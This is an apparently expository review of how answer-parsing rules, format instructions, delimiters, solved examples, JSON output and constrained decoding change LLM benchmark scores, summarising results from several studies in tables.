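Some responses have no readable answer because of the model rather than the parser. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* describes long responses in which models contradict themselves in loops or fail to stop. If the model caused the failure, that is a reason to count the response as wrong rather than leave it out, even though the parser worked correctly and there is no answer to mark.

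Leaving data out makes sense when the cause has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Temkit collected 990 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 8,190 from most of the other models, because of a daily limit on API use. It would be wrong to mark the missing replies as errors. A reply that repeats one character until it hits the token limit is different, because the model produced it in response to the question and a user would have got the same useless output.

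Excluding questions that a model fails to answer can give it a higher score than if it had answered them incorrectly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. A second model gets the same 60 right, but on 20 of the others it falls into a loop and never answers. Excluding those 20 questions raises the second model's score from 60% to 75%, while counting them as wrong leaves both models at 60%.

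Dropping unparsed responses instead of marking them wrong has little overall effect when parsing rarely fails. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the parser missed 1.3% of answers, so dropping those responses can add at most 1.3 points to overall accuracy. The effect on individual models could be larger. The paper found wasteful patterns such as self-contradiction and failure to stop mostly in models trained to write long chains of thought. If those patterns also cause parse failures, dropping the failures would inflate the accuracy of the models whose long reasoning the paper criticises.

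The argument from fault holds only if the fault is diagnosed correctly. If the response contains a correct answer that the program missed, counting it as wrong lowers the score because of an extractor error. If the evaluator set the token limit too low for the task, the evaluator is partly responsible for the truncation, and rerunning with a higher limit is better than applying either rule.

Refusals are harder to classify. They are the behaviour of the model or its provider, so the strict score correctly reflects how useful the system is to someone asking those questions, but it can be a very bad guide to the model's knowledge. Claude Fable 5's refusals on RareBench capped its strict score at 0.6%, while dropping them would leave a score based on a handful of cases. The bounds on its lenient score cover almost the whole scale, but most of that range is of little use because a refusal with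 no text has no intended answer, so even the lenient score is close to zero. Neither score measures how well the model would diagnose rare diseases if it answered.

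## Answer-line instructions, delimiters and worked examples

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between scoring rules can try to reduce the number of unparsed answers. The smallest change is to reword the prompt and leave the response as ordinary text. The new prompt might require a particular last line, ask for markers around the answer, or include solved questions. Most of these changes raise the parse rate, but some also affect how much the model reasons.

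### A required last line

A typical instruction is "End with a line of the form 'Answer: X', where X is the letter of one option." Ideally, on the telescope question, a model that would have stopped at "so option H is correct" will add "Answer: H" and change nothing else.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested this kind of instruction on eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their free prompt asked only for the correct answer. The constrained prompt added "Answer exactly as 'Answer: [label]'". A third prompt asked for the reasoning first and then for an answer in the same form, and a fourth had five solved examples and no format instruction. These are the average results on MMLU-Redux, 5,700 expert-checked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

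| Prompt | Parse failures | Score with patterns | Score with xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Constrained | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning, then the answer line | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Five solved examples | 0.8% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

The program tries 18 regular-expression patterns in order. Its score is the strict score because parse failures count as wrong. The score from xFinder, a language model built to extract answers, estimates the lenient score.

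The constrained prompt removed about nine in ten parse failures, but the strict score barely changed. The xFinder score fell by 1.7 points, which suggests that the models gave fewer correct answers and that this cancelled out the gain from more parseable answers. The parse rate and strict score alone would not have shown this harm. The xFinder score fell for seven of the eight models, by up to 3.2 points, and rose by one point for Mistral 7B.

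The most likely cause is that the constrained prompt discouraged reasoning. Neither prompt asked for reasoning, but the free prompt allowed it, and the answer came about 100 characters into the response on average. A model could easily read "Answer exactly as" in the constrained prompt as applying to the whole response. The loss was also larger in subjects where written reasoning tends to help: 2.5 points in science and mathematics, compared with zero in the humanities. These figures need some caution, because the paper's scores for all four subject groups are lower than its overall score, which is impossible for an average. On two other tests, the xFinder score fell by 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and did not fall on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science facts.

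Part of the 1.7-point fall may be due to xFinder's errors, since it often picks an option when human readers find no valid answer. Annotators found no valid answer in 16 of 250 responses to the free prompt and 5 of 250 to the constrained one, so the free prompt produced more responses that xFinder could wrongly score as correct.

For zero-shot chain-of-thought, the most useful comparison is between the two prompts that require "Answer: [label]", because they differ mainly in whether they ask for reasoning. With the request for reasoning, the xFinder score was 2.3 points higher, but the strict score was about the same because parse failures rose from 0.6% to 8.2% and offset the gain. A firmer instruction would not have fixed many of these failures. The token limit was only 512, and in a sample of 250 responses to the reasoning prompt, annotators found 10 that had run out of tokens and 11 with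 conflicting answers.

Molfese and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for reasoning without specifying a format, so their results can't show whether adding an answer line to such a prompt does any harm. It seems safer to apply the format only to the end of the response, for example with "Reason step by step. Then write one last line, 'Answer: X'."

The instruction also has to specify what X stands for. Do and colleagues asked four models to reason about MMLU questions and then give either the letter of an option or its text. All four complied more often when asked for the letter. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) complied in 92.7% of responses when asked for the letter and 44.1% when asked for the text. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 93.2% and 2.2%. On a question from another benchmark, Gemma 7B gave the letter A when the prompt had asked for the option's text. A human reader would accept that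 answer, but a program that compares it with the option's text would reject it.

### Short answers and warnings

An answer line can be easy to find and still contain too much. This matters most on benchmarks that score the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the key. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall $R$, the share of the key's words that are in the answer. If the key is "mountain ranges" and the model answers "parts of two mountain ranges", precision is 2/5 and recall is 1, so

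$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 + 1} \approx 0.57$$

The answer is right but gets little more than half a mark.

In *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering*, Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on DROP and HotpotQA, two benchmarks with questions about written passages. Their zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer in the form "The answer is _". Two more sentences told the model to keep the final answer short and not to repeat the question in it. Removing those two sentences lowered F1 by more than 10% on both benchmarks. Removing the request for step-by-step reasoning lowered F1 by 8% on DROP and 2% on HotpotQA.

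So two sentences about style changed the score more than the instruction to reason did. Most of that difference probably came from phrasing rather than comprehension, although F1 alone cannot separate the two. The prompt also failed to standardise the words before the answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "The final answer is", "Final answer is" or "Answer:" instead, so Zhu and colleagues widened the parser to accept these variants.

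Cohen and Cohen (2024) also disclosed rewording prompts. In *Watch Your Steps*, they compared a new prompting method with the existing chain-of-thought prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied tasks. They edited the existing prompts, which each had three solved examples, to make the output easier to parse and, in rare cases, to correct reasoning errors in the examples. Both kinds of edit could raise the score, but correcting the reasoning also changes what the model learns from the prompt. Their baseline average of 85.5% is therefore not strictly comparable with results from the original prompts. They developed the new method's prompts on 60 questions per task and tested on the rest, which reduced the risk of fitting the wording to the test questions.

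Some prompts give a reason for the format, such as "A program will read your answer, so follow the format exactly." Molfese et al., Do et al. and Zhu et al. did not test such a warning, so its effect is uncertain. The warning doesn't describe the format, so it can help only if the model can already follow the format but otherwise wouldn't. It might also lead the model to skip the reasoning and return a bare answer, or to switch to a format such as JSON because the reader is a program. "The program reads only the last line" is probably better, because it specifies where the format matters and leaves the model free to reason above that line.

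### Delimiters

An answer line marks where the answer starts but may not mark where it ends, so a program may read "H) 4" instead of "H". Delimiters mark both ends. Common choices are `\boxed{H}`, from the typesetting language LaTeX, and tags such as `<ANSWER>` and `</ANSWER>`.

Do and colleagues compared seven ways of wrapping the answer, using instructions that began "Wrap your final answer". They tested Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGPT on five benchmarks, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. For wrappers with markers, a response counted as following the format only if it contained a single pair of markers with an answer of the expected type between them. The estimated score is the strict score divided by the format-following rate.

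The table gives the averages over all models and benchmarks, then ChatGPT's results on 200 GSM8K questions with step-by-step reasoning:

| Wrapping | Format followed, all runs | Estimated score, all runs | Format followed, ChatGPT on GSM8K | Estimated score, ChatGPT on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 75.1% | 33.8 | 100.0% | 44.0 |
| Bold | 57.1% | 31.7 | 96.0% | 24.4 |
| Italics | 59.6% | 30.2 | 79.0% | 30.6 |
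| Double square brackets | 60.9% | 33.5 | 98.5% | 69.0 |
| Double parentheses | 60.7% | 28.6 | 97.5% | 63.8 |
| "So the answer is: [placeholder]" | 72.5% | 37.2 | 98.0% | 60.3 |
| Triple quotation marks | 18.6% | 24.6 | 61.0% | 24.0 |

The models followed the instructions for answer tags and the placeholder most often, and those for triple quotation marks least often. Tags also rarely appear by accident. When Do and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reason step by step on MMLU, the share of responses that followed the bold format fell from 98.8% to 64.1%, while the share for answer tags stayed at about 89%. The bold format's share may have fallen because the model also used bold type in its reasoning, so the extractor could no longer identify which bold text was the answer.

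The average estimated scores deserve little weight. On MMLU without reasoning, Mistral 7B followed the instruction to use triple quotation marks in 0.03% of responses. All of those were correct, so its estimated accuracy was 100%, and that figure went into the average for triple quotation marks.

ChatGPT's scores on GSM8K are harder to dismiss, because it followed most of the formats almost every time. With step-by-step reasoning, its estimated score was 24.4 when the format was bold and 69.0 when it was double square brackets. Without reasoning, the scores were 23.0 and 21.3. An evaluator would therefore conclude that reasoning added about 1 point if they used bold, but about 48 points if they used double square brackets.

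The asterisks probably lowered the score so much because the text inside them was often something other than the bare answer, not because they made the model's arithmetic worse. Do and colleagues scored GSM8K by F1, which penalises extra words, and noticed that models often put quotation marks or parentheses around parts of the context as well as the answer. They attribute the differences between wrappings to training, which makes some markers more familiar to a model than others. Reading the low-scoring responses would show whether the mistakes were in the arithmetic or in the wrapping.

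MMLU answers are single letters, so extra words cannot earn partial credit. ChatGPT's strict scores with reasoning ranged from 30.3% to 63.6% across the seven wrappings, while its estimated scores ranged from 64.8% to 75.9%. Most of the spread in strict scores therefore came from how often ChatGPT followed the format.

Small differences in these results mean little. The paper's appendix gives identical wording for two MMLU experiments that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a letter inside answer tags, though the main text says one of them added a phrase to clarify what counted as a letter. ChatGPT's estimated accuracy was 45.5% in one experiment and 71.3% in the other, and Mistral 7B followed the format in 93.2% and 34.4% of responses. Either the models were extremely sensitive to the added phrase or the measurements are unreliable.

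### Repeating the instruction

Do and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT each wrapping instruction three times, on MMLU without reasoning. This generally helped, but the placeholder wrapping was a major exception. For the other six wrappings, the average format-following rate rose from 69.1% to 78.3%, with the biggest gain for double parentheses (from 49.4% to 81.0%). Estimated accuracy rose or stayed the same for all six.

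With the placeholder, the format-following rate fell from 96.4% to 9.4%. The repeated prompt contained several blanks, apparently making it unclear which one ChatGPT should fill in. Its estimated accuracy also fell, from 66.2% to 30.3%, but so few responses followed the format that the second figure is a poor guide to accuracy in the rest.

The paper concludes that repetition reduces format bias, which it defines as the variance of estimated accuracy across the wrappings. But it wrongly compares a "before" variance of 235 for the strict scores with an "after" variance of 147 for the estimated ones. Recalculated from the paper's own scores, the variance in estimated accuracy rose from 61 to 147. Without the placeholder wrapping, it fell from 63 to 19, so repetition did make the other six wrappings more alike. It would have made the problem much worse for an evaluator who used it with a fill-in-the-blank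 instruction.

### Solved examples

Solved examples show the answer format instead of describing it, but they make the test no longer zero-shot. They also show the model how to approach a question and how much to write, so a higher score might come from answers that are easier to parse, better answers, or both.

In tests by Molfese and colleagues, the strict score was 2.5 points higher with five examples than with the free prompt, but the xFinder score was only 1.0 point higher. More than half of the apparent gain therefore probably came from answers being easier to parse.

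In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a case where easier answer extraction seemed to explain the whole gain. They tested a range of open models on GSM8K and MATH with prompts that all asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside `\boxed{}`. For GSM8K, however, the harness they used, OpenCompass, ignored the box and took the last number in the response. In one zero-shot response, the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box, but the harness extracted 12.

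This problem would not lower the parse rate, because the extractor still found a number. Adding eight solved examples raised the score because each ended with a sentence such as "So the answer is `\boxed{6}`." Models that copied this ending put the answer last, so the last number was the right one to extract.

To find out which part of the examples was responsible for the benefit, Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of the examples' text with "xxx" and kept the faulty extractor. The benefit shrank at each step, but the examples still helped after the questions and reasoning had been replaced and only the closing "So the answer is ..." remained. When they replaced that phrase too, accuracy returned to about the zero-shot level.

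They then changed the extractor to read the number in the box. With this correction applied to every prompt, they chose eight examples by each of seven methods, including random selection. For strong models such as Qwen2.5 72B, the examples generally did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and sometimes did worse. The few exceptions were mostly on GSM8K, where some sets of examples scored around 0.2 points higher.

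After the correction, some weaker or older models (Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) still scored considerably higher with solved examples, presumably because the examples taught them something about working through the problems. The same examples can therefore help one model format its answers and help another solve the problems.

Similar scores can also hide many changed answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong zero-shot and 182 wrong with eight examples, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The other 183 of the 1,319 questions that it missed at least once were right under one prompt and wrong under the other. The examples may not have caused all of these changes, since any rewording can alter some answers, and Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral rewording for comparison.

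Examples can also make a model less accurate while raising its strict score. Do and colleagues added five examples to ChatGPT's MMLU prompts, which did not ask for reasoning. Averaged over the seven wrappings, the format-following rate rose from 73.0% to 85.3% and the strict score from 43.5% to 45.5%, but estimated accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

Some of that fall may not be real, because the earlier estimate is too high if the unreadable responses were less accurate than the rest. But this cannot explain the result for bold, where nearly all responses followed the format with and without examples. The strict score for bold fell from 66.6% to 56.7%. Even if every response that broke the format after the change had contained a correct answer, the lenient score would have been only 59.5%, so the lenient score fell by at least seven points.

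A model can also learn the format without being able to do the task. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K. This is a base model, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions. With a zero-shot prompt that asked for an answer in tags, 62.6% of responses were well formatted but only 0.08% (one of 1,319) were correct. One response repeated the question, and another had fragments of web-page code inside the tags.

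Three solved examples raised the share of well-formatted responses to 94.2% and accuracy to 18.27%. Better formatting explains very little of this gain, because accuracy among well-formatted responses rose from about 0.1% to about 19%. This is an extreme case, since most evaluations use instruction-trained models, but it shows that a model can have a high parse rate and still get almost no answers right.

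Hou then trained the model with rewards, starting from the prompt with three examples. When the reward depended only on format, 97% of responses were well formatted, but accuracy reached 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy to 44.4%. At one point, Hou mistakenly evaluated the format-trained models with the training reward, so the software reported their format-following rate, close to 100%, as their accuracy.

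## Structured output and constrained decoding

An evaluator can ask for the whole response as structured data, such as JSON or XML, instead of asking for an answer line. A program can then look up the answer by name rather than search for it in prose. The evaluator can either request the structure in the prompt or enforce it by blocking invalid tokens as the model generates. Both methods can greatly raise the parse rate, but researchers disagree about which makes models less accurate.

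### Requesting a structure

JSON stores data in named fields. A good JSON response to the telescope question would be:

`{"reasoning": "The other focal length is 80 cm, and 80 / 20 = 4.", "answer": "H"}`

The prompt usually includes a schema, which lists the fields and what each may contain. A standard JSON parser loads the response, and the harness reads the `answer` field. XML marks the answer with tags instead, such as `<answer>H</answer>`. The harness ignores option letters mentioned in the reasoning because they are in a different field.

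The drawback is that one small slip can make the whole object unreadable. A strict parser rejects output with a missing quotation mark, a sentence before the opening brace, or a Markdown code fence (triple backticks) around the object. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for JSON on GSM8K and accepted only a bare object. The parse rate was 98.6% for Qwen3.5 4B, 62.6% for Qwen3 8B and 0.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Besides missing or broken JSON, they found two common failures in which a human reader could still find the answer: an object inside a code fence, and ordinary prose with an object at the end.

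### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents these errors during generation. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The decoder works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_t} p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

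Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and everything generated so far, and $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the model's total probability for allowed tokens before the constraint is applied.

Suppose the correct answer is option H, whose value is 4, and that at the start of the answer field a model gives 50% probability to "4", 30% to "I" and 20% to "H". If the schema allows only the letters A to J, then $Z_t$ is 0.5, and the probabilities become 60% for I and 40% for H. The mask raises the expected strict score, which counts only the letter H as correct, from 20% to 40%. It lowers the expected lenient score, for which a careful reader would also accept "4", from 70% to 40%.

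Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let $Y^*$ be the correct answer in the required form. Its probability becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. The proof treats a correct answer in any other form as wrong, so it applies to the strict score. It also assumes that the mask does not affect the reasoning. When the reasoning is inside the JSON object, the mask can affect it, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the result is then unpredictable.

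Their GSM8K results show how much of the gain comes from readability. Dividing the strict score by the parse rate gives the accuracy among responses that the parser could read:

| Model | Parse rate, JSON requested | Strict score, JSON requested | Accuracy among parsed responses | Strict score, JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
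| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |

Forcing JSON output raised the strict score by up to 46 points, but the models were hardly more accurate than they had been on the parseable responses without it.

Masking can also do harm because it checks only whether the next token is valid. If a model would normally begin with a sentence of working, $Z_t$ is small at the first token because few likely openings start with a brace. The mask forces the brace anyway, and the model must continue from an opening it would rarely have produced. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated distortion a "projection tax", which grows as the model gives less probability to valid tokens.

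### Field order

A model generates text from left to right, so it can only build on what it has already written. If the `answer` field comes before `reasoning`, the model answers before it has written any reasoning, and the test no longer measures chain-of-thought reasoning. The parse rate doesn't show this because a JSON parser accepts the fields in either order.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case on Last Letter, a task that requires joining the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text, 25.2% when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.8% in JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON but not to enforce a schema. Every JSON-mode response gave the answer before the reasoning. Constrained decoding can prevent this if the schema puts the reasoning first and the decoder enforces the order.

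Leaving out the reasoning field can do similar damage. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks. Forcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid responses from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a smaller test of four models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

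### An early warning and a rebuttal

*Let Me Speak Freely?* was the first prominent report that structured output makes models less accurate. Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine versions of each prompt. These are average zero-shot scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested, with schema | JSON mode | Parse errors, JSON requested |
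|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | not tested | 60.07% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% | 22.75% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. This holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parse errors, but not for Claude 3 Haiku. With 60% of its responses unparsed, Haiku could score at most 40%, so parse failures account for at least 46 of the 63 points it lost. Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema. Having a model repair the unparseable responses also raised scores.

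Structured output often helped on classification tasks. On DDXPlus, which asks for one of 49 diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers.

The company .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt blamed the paper's prompts and its use of a second language model to read the answers. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, and mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on that model with better prompts, using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, the score rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, which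 involves tracking a series of swaps.

These gains are small. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so four points is six questions. The complaint about the prompts is convincing, but the rerun addresses a narrower question than the original paper did. Castillo (2024) noted in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that the prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter contained JSON examples in both conditions. Kurt therefore showed that masking did no harm when the prompt already asked for JSON, but did not show whether asking for JSON does harm.

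Castillo rewrote the free-text prompts so that they were fully free-text, and got similar results for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o mini. With no solved examples, GPT-4o mini scored about the same on GSM8K and Last Letter in free text as with an enforced JSON schema, but on Shuffled Objects it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with the schema. With three examples, that gap grew to 27 points.

### The Format Tax

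Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the performance loss from asking for a format separately from the loss from constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight and four commercial models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tests were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and ZebraLogic (500 multiple-choice logic puzzles). They also used WritingBench, which had 500 open-ended writing tasks.

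The baseline prompt described the task but not the format. The other prompts added a grammar for the format, two solved examples, or both, and Lee and colleagues ran each with and without constrained decoding. They scored the reasoning tests leniently, so a model did not lose marks for a broken format if its answer was still recognisable. For MATH-500, they replaced their answer-matching program with a language model as judge because the program missed too many correct answers in structured responses. This reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss was due to scoring errors.

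The paper covers six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, each with and without constrained decoding, for a total of 144 combinations, which it calls cells. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 cells and rose significantly in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Significant losses occurred in 40 of the 48 MATH-500 cells, 26 of the 48 ZebraLogic cells and only 6 of the 48 GPQA cells, partly because GPQA is a small test. The cells are not fully independent, since all eight for a given model and test share one free-form run, but chance variation in a few of those runs is unlikely to explain so many more losses than gains.

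These are the average changes in accuracy over the three reasoning tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
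| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open models, a request with both a grammar and examples lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found that the request alone had a significant effect in 36 of the 72 combinations of open model, test and format. Only 3 combinations had a significant loss that appeared solely with constrained decoding. Some researchers have developed sampling methods to correct the distortion from masking, but these can't recover accuracy already lost because of the prompt.

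Constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%. If valid and invalid responses were equally accurate, marking invalid responses wrong would have made the score rise from about 32% to 51%, even though the models gave slightly fewer correct answers.

The newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a particular format. However, when Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to use formats other than JSON, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points with XML and 29 with LaTeX. It filled the answer tags with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON. An extractor would find text in every such response, so the parse rate would be high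 despite the drop in accuracy.

On the writing test, asking for LaTeX lowered quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points across five models with thinking off. To check whether the judge was penalizing the markup itself, Lee and colleagues also had it score the text with the markup removed, and the losses were about the same.

### Shortened reasoning and how to avoid it

Lee and colleagues think a format request lowers accuracy by compressing or redirecting the visible reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of free-text and structured responses to the same question, the structured response was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model was right in free text, it was least often wrong in the structured format if the two responses had similar lengths. It was wrong more than 40% of the time if the structured response was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly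 the same with and without constrained decoding.

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Lee and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, where two free-form responses to the same question would also differ in length and sometimes in correctness. These differences are probably larger on hard questions, so they could produce part of the pattern even if format had no effect. Comparing two free-form runs would show how much of the pattern is due to sampling.

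The results of two remedies fit the explanation better. The first is to let the model answer with no mention of a format, then reformat the answer in a second call, much as Kojima and colleagues did. Compared with a single structured response, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second is to turn on the model's thinking mode, so that it reasons in a separate block before the formatted output. This improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points, though some of the gain comes from more reasoning. Thinking did not reliably help on the writing test.

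On GPQA, two-call reformatting raised Qwen3 8B's score 7 points above its free-form score and OLMo 3.1 32B's 8 points above. Copying a finished answer into a new format cannot make it more accurate, so either the extractor missed some correct answers in the free-form responses or the second call supplied answers that the first had not reached. An evaluator can check which happened by comparing the answers before and after reformatting.

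A single call can achieve the same separation if constrained decoding starts late. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons in free text until a trigger token switches the constraint on, which adds only 5 to 20 tokens. When the trigger came too early, it cut the reasoning short, and GSM8K performance dropped by more than 30%. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model instead writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the constrained response with the draft in context. On GSM8K, this raised the share of responses that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1B model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5B model.

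### When a format raises the score

Requesting a format can also make a model more accurate than the original prompt did. In *The Format Tax*, requesting JSON raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on ZebraLogic by 13.5 points, and requesting Markdown raised Grok 4.1 Fast's by 11.9. Lee and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen cases per model in which only the structured response was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors rather than answers that the scorer had missed. The template apparently helped the models work through the clues more reliably.

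Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form responses by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. A JSON field for reasoning made it go step by step, and its accuracy on ZebraLogic rose by 8.4 points. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-form responses to the puzzles. Requiring a reasoning field prevented this. An evaluator who adopted JSON only to make answers parseable would also have improved the models' problem-solving, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

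The mask can also reveal part of the answer. For Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues required exactly four letters because each question has four names. In one response, the reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the final answer was "oya". With the four-letter rule, the output became "oyaa", which is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues do not name the model that produced that example. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON, forcing valid JSON left its score at 53.6%, and also requiring a four-letter answer raised it to 71.0%. Some of that gain comes from fair formatting fixes, such as removing the spaces from "H E N E". In the "oyaa" case, though, the model's stated answer was wrong, and the harness supplied the information that corrected it.

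### Verma's opposite conclusion

Verma's book has a chapter called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Verma tested three open models on 200 GSM8K questions with five random seeds, using version 0.23 of the vLLM inference engine and with thinking turned off. Each model answered in free text, then with JSON requested in the prompt, then with constrained decoding. The last two rows are in percentage points, and a negative cost is a gain:

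| Measure | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy with JSON forced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of forcing | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

In an earlier run, the request seemed to lower Qwen3 8B's score by 27 points. Verma noticed that the free-text score, 27.2%, was implausibly low for this model. Thinking mode was on, and the responses were running out of tokens before the answer. Turning thinking mode off removed the effect.

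The evidence for the chapter's title comes mainly from Llama. Forcing JSON lowered Qwen's score by the equivalent of two or three questions out of 200, and Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy. The two studies' findings are also closer than their titles suggest. In the condition in *The Format Tax* most like Verma's, JSON on MATH-500, asking for the format lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average. Constrained decoding lowered them by another 4.3 points, well above its overall average of 1.6.

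Both studies included Qwen3 8B, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement. Requesting JSON lowered that model's score on MATH-500 by 9.1 points in *The Format Tax* but raised its score on GSM8K by 4.2 points in Verma's test. Question difficulty is a likely reason, because GSM8K problems need only a few steps and shortened reasoning may still be enough. Results from Nguyen and colleagues support this. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B scored 90.9% with forced JSON and 91.4% when it reasoned freely first.

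Some of the gain from requesting JSON could come from scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to credit correct answers in any format. If Verma's extractor missed some correct answers in free text, requesting JSON would have raised the score by making them easier to find. That increase could have hidden a small decline in reasoning.

Llama's 25-point loss is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues tested no Llama model, but Nguyen and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with a schema that put reasoning first. That model scored 71.8% with forced JSON, about five points below the 76.4% it scored when it reasoned freely and a second model reformatted the answer. Verma's schema may therefore matter, but the chapter does not include the schema, the prompts or the token limit. The schema must have allowed some reasoning, since Qwen3 8B could hardly have scored 93.9% without any. If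 it let the model choose the order of the fields, Llama may have put the answer first, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

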